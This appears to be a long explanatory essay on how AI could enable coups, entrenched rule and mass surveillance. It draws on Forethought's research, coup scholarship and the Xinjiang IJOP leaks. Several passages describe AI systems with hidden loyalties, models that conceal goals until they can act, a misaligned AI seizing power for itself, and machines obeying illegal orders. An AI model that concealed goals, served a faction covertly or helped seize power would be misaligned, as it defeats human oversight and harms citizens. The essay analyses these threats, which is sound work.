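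Amodei also criticised his government, and it tried to cut his company, Anthropic, off from much of the economy. Anthropic sued, winning in one court and losing in another. The Pentagon was still calling the company a risk when it went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

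## How AI could let a leader seize power and keep it

Today, even a president who controls an AI company needs people to carry out unlawful orders, such as locking the parliament building, drawing up arrest lists and persuading the army not to interfere. In an AI-enabled coup, machines would do most of this work.

### Why rulers need other people

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, founded selectorate theory, a proposed explanation of how rulers keep their helpers loyal. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In an American presidential election, S is roughly the registered voters and W is the voters who deliver 270 votes in the Electoral College. In a military dictatorship,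 W may be a few dozen generals, security chiefs and business owners.

The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and that supporters will desert for a better offer. In a simplified version, the state has revenue R, and a rival promises to divide all of it among his own coalition of W people. A current supporter would receive R/W if the rival included her. But the rival can pick his coalition from the whole selectorate of S people, so her chance of being in it is only W/S. Her expected gain from deserting is therefore (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S. The leader has to pay each of his W supporters slightly more than that, or about W × R/S in total, and can keep the rest.

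Suppose the revenue is $1 billion and the selectorate has a million members. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters must pay each a little over $1,000, and keeps about $999 million. If the ruler needed 500,000 supporters, he or she would pay each the same amount but spend half the revenue.

A small coalition also changes what is worth spending the money on. With $100 million and 100 essential supporters, a ruler can give each supporter $1 million, which few would trade for a better road. Divided among 10 million voters, the same money comes to $10 each, and they would probably rather have the road. The theory therefore predicts that dictators will hand out villas and import licences while elected leaders build hospitals, though both do some of each.

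A large selectorate makes supporters easier to replace. Under the tsars, senior posts in Russia went mainly to aristocrats. The Communists opened them to people of any background, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates knew that he could find thousands of others to do their jobs, which helps explain why they were so submissive. Jessica Weeks objects in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that members of a ruling group often have power of their own, based on seniority or competence, and may keep it when the ruler falls. A leader would then have to give them more to keep them loyal than the formula suggests.

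Even well-paid supporters may desert a ruler they expect to lose. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks coups are coordination problems. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they agree with.

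Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. Or they call the senior generals into a room, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a plotter with a tenth of the army can beat a president whom most soldiers prefer, because the president's supporters can't safely ask one another where they stand. The same tactic can defeat a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but his side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who then called off their attack on parliament.

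The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers held much of the city centre and some undecided colleagues were leaning towards supporting them, until the emperor, whom the army considered divine, ordered the rebellion put down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Japanese case fits Singh's theory better than Orbach allows, because every officer knew that the others would obey the emperor. The Turkish case is harder to reconcile with the theory, and suggests that plotters today would have to control far more than one broadcaster.

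### How many people can keep a plot secret

Plotters have to avoid arrest before they can persuade anyone that they have won. Suppose each accomplice keeps the secret with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.90 chance that 10 people all keep the secret, a 0.37 chance for 100 people, and a 0.00004 chance for 1,000. If AI could replace 990 of the 1,000, the chance of secrecy would rise to 0.90, provided that the AI systems did not report the plot.

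The figure of 0.99 is an illustration, and small changes to it greatly change the odds of secrecy. If each accomplice were reliable with probability 0.999, a plot of 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of staying secret.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Accomplices often share a regiment, a grievance or a fear of the secret police, so they tend to all keep quiet or all talk. If nobody would ever talk in half of all plots, and each person in the other half stays silent with probability 0.98, the average probability of silence is still 0.99. But a plot of 1,000 people now has about a 50% chance of staying secret, more than 10,000 times the earlier figure. Large plots are therefore more likely to stay secret than the simple calculation implies, so replacing people with AI would improve the odds by less.

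Copies of one AI model behave far more alike than soldiers do. If one copy would report a plot when it saw certain evidence, nearly all of them would. A plotter who uses a thousand copies is therefore relying on something closer to one accomplice than a thousand. This helps him greatly if he has judged the model correctly, but if he hasn't, the whole workforce may turn against him at once. Using many copies also adds some risk, because each works on a different task and any of them might come across the evidence.

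A leader who plans a coup in secret still needs soldiers to carry it out, and most of them learn about it when their orders arrive. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, who had kept his plan within a small circle, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Machines that carried out his orders promptly might have cleared the building before the vote.

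### Singular loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The most detailed account of how AI could remove these obstacles is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at work useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say such systems would have to be much more capable than the ones they knew of in 2025.

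They estimate the size of an AI workforce by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that a future AI system could match a person while using as much computation as a brain, which they put at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. By 2030, they think, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as the average American worker. A single project might therefore have as much labour as 5 million to 50 billion people could provide.

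The ten-thousandfold range reflects how little anyone knows about the brain. Both ends correspond to the same amount of computing, about 10²³ operations a second. Even the low end is more than the number of civilians who work for the US federal government. However, the estimate doesn't cover how soon AI will become as efficient as a brain, and a company would normally rent most of its copies to customers. Extra copies also help little with tasks that have to wait for outside events, such as a factory opening or a court ruling.

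A leader could openly turn such a workforce against the constitution by giving it singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one leader or small group above the law. This need not begin with a plan for a coup, because leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems and their subordinates have ordinary reasons to agree. Forethought describes a military that hurries to replace soldiers with robots because a rival power is doing the same. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some cases obey an illegal order without anyone having intended it.

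An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group. It would do its official job well while waiting for a chance to help them. Company heads are the most likely to install hidden loyalties, since they have no public authority over the army and could not openly ask it to accept weapons loyal to them. If AI systems did most of a company's research, one generation with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next, and eventually to systems the company sold to the state. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until they have an opportunity to act on it. These models show that concealment is possible in a laboratory, but fooling an army's inspectors for years would be much harder.

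Exclusive access means that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. The heads of AI companies have it by default before they release a model. A government would have to take it, for instance by restricting the best models on security grounds or by setting up a single national project. People with exclusive access could use the AI to develop legal and political strategies that their opponents could not match, or to break into computers that others believed were safe. In the extreme case, they could design weapons and have automated factories build them, without workers who might notice and tell others.

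Each of the three makes the others easier to achieve. A head of state with exclusive access to superior AI could ask it how to win approval for obedient military systems, and a company head could use such AI to make a hidden loyalty harder to find. Davidson expects that heads of state would usually not need to hide an AI's loyalty to them, since they could claim that obedience to the president is simply how a government works.

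### An elected leader's route

Established democracies have rarely suffered military coups, but elected leaders have dismantled them from within. Political scientists call it an executive coup, or self-coup, when a head of government removes the last effective checks on his own power. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 and soon obtained a new constitution. In 2004 his allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled it with supporters. Venezuela was no longer a democracy by most assessments in 2020, seven years after his death. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party used the two-thirds majority it won in 2010 to write a new constitution and reshape the courts. Both changes happened gradually and without a military takeover.

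Leaders who take this route depend heavily on other people. After a long strike at Venezuela's state oil company, Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of its employees in 2003. He won, but the company, whose revenue the country depended on, lost much of its expertise. A leader with capable AI could dismiss workers like these and keep producing oil.

The first step might be popular. A new president promises shorter queues and lower costs, and agencies begin to use AI for permits, tax inspections and benefits. He then requires the systems to prioritise presidential directives, with only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign and newspapers object, but a court lets the programme continue because the president has authority over the executive branch. Officials can then no longer delay an order by refusing to carry it out, because the AI systems carry it out instead.

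Once AI made up for a shortage of enforcement staff, a tax agency could examine every return from an opposition donor, and a prosecutor could search every contract signed by a hostile mayor for a technical offence. Each case might be legally sound even though the choice of targets was political. AI would make it just as easy to monitor opponents. AI systems designed to serve the leader may be most dangerous in institutions that exist to check the leader's power, such as an electoral commission.

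AI could also weaken accountability by changing where governments get their revenue. In some oil-rich countries, governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to care whether their citizens prosper. If a handful of AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, a president could lose the support of workers and small businesses without losing much revenue. In selectorate theory's terms, he could shrink his winning coalition, the group of supporters he needs to stay in power, and still have plenty of money to share with it.

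The armed forces would probably come last. In June 2020, President Trump threatened to use active-duty troops against protests in American cities, and his defence secretary, Mark Esper, publicly opposed it. The troops were not sent in, and Trump dismissed Esper that November. Davidson told AXRP that it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. He thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but its drafters did not write rules for robots, and judges who read the text strictly might find nothing that forbids this.

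The final step might involve no shooting. In one scenario, the president ignores a court order and a crowd gathers to protest, as it has before, but this time drones clear the square and send everyone home. Everyone can see that the machines will obey the president, so officials who had been waiting to see which side would prevail conclude that the president has won. This solves Singh's coordination problem in the president's favour.

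An elected leader can take this route almost entirely in the open, so it does not depend on many people keeping a secret. The leader risks losing votes, lawsuits and elections, but can try again after most defeats. This makes the route more plausible than a sudden robot uprising ordered by a company head. It also gives opponents years to act, because they can read the contracts and directives as they appear.

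### Where the argument could fail

An AI that writes excellent code may still be a poor political adviser, because few political questions have answers that a machine can check. Davidson expects AI to become persuasive before it becomes good at strategy, because training data contain many arguments along with people's reactions to them, but few clean examples of political plans and their results. If he is right, AI would write excellent speeches for a would-be autocrat some time before it could give him a reliable plan. But a leader on the open route hardly needs a brilliant plan, since he could decide without an AI's advice to have every military robot answer to him.

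Replacing soldiers with robots is a bigger obstacle. Soldiers can find food, fix a truck and talk their way past a frightened crowd, while a robot needs power, spare parts and somebody to repair it. Robots that can replace infantry do not yet exist, and an army would buy them gradually. It would also use hundreds of systems from different contractors, and Davidson concedes that one company's AI might find it very hard to keep secret control of them all. The military already looks for foreign sabotage and could find domestic sabotage in the same way.

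He replies that a coup needs only a small part of the army. If 10% of the systems actively help the plotters and the rest do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotters may get the appearance of victory that Singh describes. This reply is convincing about the coup itself, but less so about holding power over the following year. Ghana's officers once seized power and later gave it up because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. To avoid this, a ruler would need AI to run ports, hospitals and power stations without the people who run them now. Keeping power against a hostile population therefore requires much more advanced technology than taking it.

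If the president's opponents have AI too, they might be able to stop him. Their access would largely defeat a leader who relied on having better advice than everyone else, but it would do less against singular loyalty, where AI systems obey the leader alone. An opposition party can use the best model in the world to analyse the president's plans, but it has no right to install that model on the army's robots or to sign orders for an automated ministry. Competing suppliers could do more, for example if one company's software flew a drone and another's could shut it down. The two systems would have to be independent, since they would fail together if they shared a flaw or were derived from the same corrupted model.

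The AI itself might refuse to help with a coup, and if it did, every copy of the model would refuse, whereas no army has ever mutinied so completely. Refusing is harder when an official insists that an order is lawful and argues carefully for it. The system must then either accept his claim or overrule an elected commander, and many people would not want a machine to have the power to overrule one. The leader may also be able to switch to another AI supplier, as Hegseth suggested he could when Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions.

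Another objection is that an AI able to seize a country for its owner might seize it for itself. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, put it to Davidson that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, so even a 5% chance that the model was hiding its own goals should make him hesitate to give it an army. Davidson answered that companies may release such models widely despite similar doubts, so using one in a coup might seem to add little danger. He accepted that plotters would want to spread their system through the military faster than they otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment would deter some of them.

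This fear deters only leaders who suspect that something is wrong. Forethought points out that a leader who wrongly trusts a misaligned system could still use it to stage a successful coup, then lose power to it later. Citizens would have no vote under either ruler. Davidson also thinks hidden loyalties will become feasible before AI can scheme effectively for its own ends, because a large research effort could prepare the deception in advance, while a model acting alone would have to improvise.

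Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He reached it partly by assigning a probability of about 40% to each of two doubtful steps, that a powerful person decides to do something outrageous and that it works. The product is 16%, and he added that the different routes might push the total higher. In the episode description for another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, his 10% applies to a period of 30 years. There is no record of past AI-enabled coups from which to calculate a better figure. But many people have tried to take power by force when they thought they could, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

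### Could such a ruler last?

How an ordinary dictatorship ends depends heavily on human beings. Milan Svolik collected data for *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) on 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them (68%), popular uprisings 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20, and foreign intervention 16. The data exclude leaders who died naturally in office or left under their country's own rules, so they show only what removes dictators early.

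Loyal AI would protect a ruler most against the elite splits that account for two-thirds of these cases. A general could not lead his division against the ruler if it consisted of machines that the ruler controlled directly. Ministers planning a coup could offer each other little if none of them had troops. Replacing a disloyal minister would also become easier, since the ruler would no longer have to worry about who else in the ministry was loyal to that minister.

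A ruler cannot easily get rid of the people who maintain the machines, though, and selectorate theory suggests that keeping them loyal could become very expensive. Suppose the ruler needs five engineers and only eight people in the country have the skills. Each of the eight has a good chance of a place under any rival, so the ruler has to offer each of his five more than an eighth of the revenue, or over 60% in total. AI would make him safe from his elite only if he could easily replace the engineers or if the systems could maintain themselves, in which case he would have to trust machines that no other person understood.

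Revolts would also become harder. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government. The state had assembled a large force of police and soldiers, but its commanders let the crowd pass, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Machines would not be held back by having relatives in the crowd or by fear of a trial afterwards. Strikes would lose much of their effect if AI could do the strikers' work, though that again depends on robots good enough to run a power station or unload a ship. Until then, workers in a few essential industries would keep a good deal of power, so a ruler would have a strong reason to automate those industries first.

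AI could both reduce and increase a ruler's risk of assassination. A ruler guarded by machines has fewer bodyguards who might kill him, as Indira Gandhi's killed her in 1984. But if every system in the country obeys only him, his death leaves them all with no one to command them, and an attacker would gain more from killing him than from killing an ordinary president.

So far, even dictators whom nobody removed have grown old and died. Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. Stalin and Mao both died in office, and their successors relaxed control. Officials who had risen under the revolution replaced the believers who had fought for it, and they cared less about its aims. But North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, without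 giving up much control.

Caplan considered whether better surveillance, drugs and genetic screening for obedience, or longer lives for rulers could solve the problem. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. This was only his own judgement, made before modern AI. He worried most about a world government because people under totalitarian rule would then have no freer or richer country to compare with their own.

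In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how AI that can do essentially everything people can do could preserve a ruler's aims without relying on human successors. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because their members die and their replacements want slightly different things. Computers can prevent such drift in digital information by keeping many copies in different places, comparing them regularly and correcting any that differ. AI systems that understood a ruler's aims in detail could be preserved in this way, and new systems could be tested against the old ones before they took over. They argue that if an institution run by such systems also controlled overwhelming force, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

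Lock-in is a political order so well protected that nobody can change it from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that it would be technically possible, not that it is likely. They assume that engineers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which engineers cannot guarantee today. Preserving a ruler's words is also easier than applying them. After a century, the AI systems would face questions he had never considered, and two copies with identical records might answer them differently. A ruler who wanted to be able to change his mind would have to leave some way to alter the system, and whoever later controlled that mechanism could change more than he had intended.

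Lock-in can happen without a dictator. Filan told Davidson that a state can be too stable, since the United States began with an illegal revolt against Britain. An army of machines would need instructions for a constitutional crisis, such as California trying to secede with wide public support. Today nobody knows in advance what each officer would do, which leaves room for compromise. Once a government has automated its army, the people who wrote the instructions will have largely decided the outcome in advance, perhaps without realising it.

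AI would do less to remove the threat of foreign defeat than any other check on a dictator. Foreign defeat accounts for only 5% of Svolik's cases, but it ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, where the victims had little chance of ending it themselves. A ruler's foreign enemies could have loyal machines of their own, and his control over his generals would not weaken those enemies. The exception is a coup in the country that leads the world in AI. If its lead were large enough, the ruler might overpower every other state and end the outside threat. A dictator in a smaller country would remain exposed unless he could buy the systems from a stronger power or persuade it to leave him alone.

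## Surveillance and repression of citizens with AI

A leader can use AI against citizens without robot soldiers. Most repression happens long before anyone sends in troops, such as when the police identify a strike organiser and she loses her job or her passport. Secret police used to do this work with paper files and informers. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million, but they could not read most of what citizens wrote. Several governments now use AI to get around that limit, so there is far more evidence about AI surveillance than about AI-enabled coups.

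### From data to coercion

A government that wants to punish everyone who joined a march first needs data about who was there. Street cameras and phone companies already record much of this, and data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) sell the locations that phone apps collect. Recording was automated decades ago, but people still had to review the footage.

Officials then link the records, connecting each person's phone, number plate and tax file. Clerks used to do this by requesting files from each agency and comparing names and addresses. Detectives would identify strangers in a crowd by showing photographs around the neighbourhood, whereas face recognition software can compare each face with millions of passport photos. Officials use scores to decide who gets attention. An analyst might write up a few suspects a week, but a language model can summarise everyone's messages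 and rank the writers by how hostile they seem to the government.

Software can carry out some punishments without an officer. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's cameras recognised him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard showed his face, name and ID number with a message calling him untrustworthy. A bank's software can also freeze an account automatically. Arrests and interrogations still require people, so the need for labour now limits repression mainly at the end of the process.

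AI has made it much cheaper to read citizens' messages. For a rough estimate of the cost without AI, suppose the million residents of a city each write 1,000 words of messages a day. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 an hour, so reading everything would take more than 8,300 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At $45 an hour, roughly the median wage of an American detective in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they would cost $3 million a day.

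AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI launched GPT-5 mini, a small model, in August 2025 at $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. At those prices, it could read the whole city's messages for about $330 and write a 50-token note on every resident for another $100. The analysts would cost about 7,000 times as much. Even if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person, the bill would be about $2,300 a day.

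These figures exclude the cost of intercepting the messages and acting on the results. A company may also refuse the work, as Anthropic did with mass surveillance of Americans, but a government can run a downloadable model on its own computers.

### Why a search of everyone finds mostly innocent people

Mass surveillance can wrongly flag far more people than it correctly identifies, even when AI makes it cheap to read everyone's communications. Suppose 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting violence, and a test detects 99% of plotters while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The test catches 2,970 plotters and misses 30, but it also flags 2,999,970 other people. Only about 0.1% of the people flagged (2,970 of 3,002,940) are plotters.

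A flagged person is still about 100 times more likely to be a plotter than a random citizen, so the test could serve as a first filter if the next check were quick and harmless. But if each check took a detective one working day, 3 million checks would keep about 13,000 detectives busy for a year, and 999 out of every 1,000 people they investigated would be innocent.

Running more tests helps less when they make the same mistakes, as real tests tend to. A journalist who phones militants for interviews, for example, will look suspicious in her call records, her messages and her travel history. If the tests' mistakes were independent, a second test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 30,000, and a third would cut them to 300. About nine in ten of the remaining people would then be plotters.

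A government that wants to frighten people has much less reason to care about false alarms. Flagging three million people gives it a pretext to question almost anyone. The neighbours of those flagged don't know what set off the alarm, so they avoid anything that might. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that people are afraid partly because "you don't know when you're not OK".

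A test that is nearly useless for finding terrorists can be very good at finding opponents of the government, because opponents are far more common. If 30 million of the 300 million people dislike the government, a test with the same error rates would flag 29.7 million of them and 2.7 million others, so about 92% of the people it flagged would be opponents.

### The Xinjiang platform

China's government has taken AI surveillance and repression furthest in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to about 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. Officials used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose whom to investigate.

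Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, parcel deliveries and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones. Officials add details such as a person's height and car colour, and the system links all of this to the person's national ID number. It prompts an investigation when, for example, someone uses more electricity than normal or uses a phone registered to somebody else. The app also treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious and lists "often avoiding using the front door" as a warning sign.

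Most of this needed very little AI. Judging by the app's code, much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules of the form "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate", although Human Rights Watch had no login and could not see how the central system worked. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese military technology who examined leaked documents for ICIJ, made a stronger claim, calling the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement.

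The platform also needed a lot of labour. Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes since 2014, and one of them complained that colleagues' eyes were red from answering the platform's alerts. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so it monitored them as well as the residents. In 2017, the system mostly directed human labour instead of replacing it. A current language model could do much of the form-filling and cross-checking that wore those officials out.

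ICIJ published four of the platform's internal bulletins, all from June 2017. The flags could be very crude. ICIJ's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts on the same ID card three or more times. ICIJ's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) records what happened to people in four southern prefectures in a single week:

| Outcome, 19–25 June 2017 | People | Share of those flagged |
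|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| All people flagged | 24,412 | 100% |

Officials must therefore have cleared fewer than 2% of the people on the list. A serious search for terrorists among people with odd phone records would have cleared nearly everyone. But ICIJ's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) told officials to put people in "concentrated training" if they could not rule out suspicion, and to report within three days.

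The records were also poor. Bulletin 14 reports phones registered under false names, people who had moved away, and dead people whose documents others were using. It instructs officials to treat cases they cannot check as "risks within risks", so the state's own data errors counted as evidence against the people being checked.

China's government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as vocational training centres. Mulvenon judged that the documents matched the format of classified Chinese papers in every respect. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained further evidence from a separate leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged before officials sent them to camps. Only about 10% were there for terrorism or extremism, according to an AFP report in Oudtshoorn Courant (2020), and the reasons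 for flagging others included calling relatives abroad and repeatedly switching off a phone.

Foreign companies helped build China's surveillance system. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that American firms sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to China's police, government and surveillance companies over 25 years, and brought "predictive policing" to the country, despite warnings from Congress.

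### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

Xinjiang shows that a state can use such a system to detain people on a huge scale. To find out whether AI makes a regime safer, researchers have to separate its effect from everything else the police do. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to do this for face recognition in China. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 face recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with public security agencies. This let them compare unrest and police purchases in each prefecture, quarter by quarter.

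The researchers first asked whether police buy AI because of unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in police AI contracts the next quarter. But something else, such as a building boom, might cause both land protests and spending on technology. The researchers therefore used the weather as an accidental cause of unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it gives police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition.

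The researchers started with 18 weather measurements and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest, including thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That estimate depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24. The effect is probably real, but 0.24 is the safer estimate to quote.

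It is harder to measure whether police AI reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect in places where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of accumulated police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which fits the idea that police were not held back by a lack of footage. Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result does not simply reflect local governments that like new technology.

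Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs. Suppliers that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Repression can therefore fund better technology, which the firms can then sell abroad.

The evidence has weak points. The weather is random, but the police decided where to put the AI. The one-quarter reduction is only marginally significant in two of the four versions the researchers report. The unrest data also depend on news from a country that censors its press. The researchers reply that the censors usually leave local protests alone, and that the results look similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They also say that AI is not the main reason for China's stability.

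Later evidence casts doubt on how well the technology suppresses dissent. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has grown. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across China and ended with open criticism of the national leadership. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues argue that surveillance makes it riskier to organise but does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages or demolished homes.

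Both findings can be true. AI may prevent some protests while other causes produce more of them, and a rising count may partly reflect better monitoring. Surveillance also has effects that protest counts don't measure. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese counties that gained digital surveillance arrested more activists and spent less on public goods. Local governments that could identify their opponents apparently had less reason to please everyone else.

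Carrozza and colleagues worry more about countries that never had China's dense network of informers and neighbourhood committees, because their governments can now buy part of the same capability ready-made. Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia have each spent over $350 million on Chinese "safe city" surveillance, according to a 2025 report cited by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. Once police have connected such a system to the national ID database, a later government will find it hard to remove and will be tempted to keep it.

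### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments use many of the same tools, and American agencies can avoid some legal limits by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies can buy similar information from data brokers, and government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* does not cover data that anyone can purchase. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had used purchased location data without completing the privacy assessments that the law requires. In September 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was again buying access to a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones. The House of Representatives had passed a bill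 in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

The Trump administration has also linked databases that earlier governments kept apart. An executive order of March 2025 told agencies to remove barriers to sharing data, which the White House presented as a way to find waste and fraud. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give ICE the addresses of people it wanted to deport, and the acting head of the IRS resigned. The government said that tax law permits such disclosures for criminal investigations. One federal judge declined to block the agreement in May, but in November another found that the IRS had broken the law in carrying it out. Linking records is still difficult, and the IRS had matched only about 47,000 of the roughly 1.28 million people whose addresses ICE requested.

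Agencies have tried the more aggressive methods on immigrants, who have the fewest protections. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, in order to cancel their visas. In September, Judge William Young in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The administration denied having such a policy and said it was allowed to revoke visas on security grounds. The ruling did not restrict the AI searches, because the case concerned the arrests and deportations.

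ICE agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE told his staff that a match counts as definitive and that an agent may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. The department says the app is lawful. If Thompson's account is right, ICE has removed the human check on the app's errors, which can seriously harm the people it misidentifies.

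Police in India have sent vans with 360-degree cameras to demonstrations to scan the crowd and look for matches in police databases, according to the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group. Petitioners in cases before the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court have asked judges to declare this unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data. It is hard to say how much such scanning deters people from protesting, and Tech Policy Press, though critical of the technology, concedes that there may not yet be extensive evidence of its effects on protesters.

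These cases differ from Xinjiang in that reporters exposed the programmes, an inspector general criticised his own department, and people sued and sometimes won. Human Rights Watch makes the same comparison, noting that courts and a free press help expose abuses in democracies but that surveillance can still erode democratic institutions. Agencies had usually been using the tools for months or years before a judge reviewed them, and a court order could not undo what officials had already learned.

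### The public-safety case

Governments defend surveillance mainly by saying that it saves lives, and some of the threats are real. Riots in Xinjiang's capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in Chinese cities from 2013. China's embassy in London told ICIJ's partners in 2019 that there had been no terrorist incident in the region for three years. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and even if it is true, it does not show that the surveillance platform prevented attacks, because the state introduced checkpoints, mass detention and travel bans at the same time. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the platform monitors has no clear connection with terrorism.

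The United States ran a programme that collected records of most domestic phone calls. Officials had a good chance to prove its worth because they could show its results to a watchdog with security clearance, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board reported in 2014 that it could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat against the United States. This sort of result is to be expected when very few people are plotting attacks, because even an accurate search can flag far more innocent people than plotters.

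Ordinary cameras do somewhat better. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies and found that video surveillance cut crime by about 13%, with the clearest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime.

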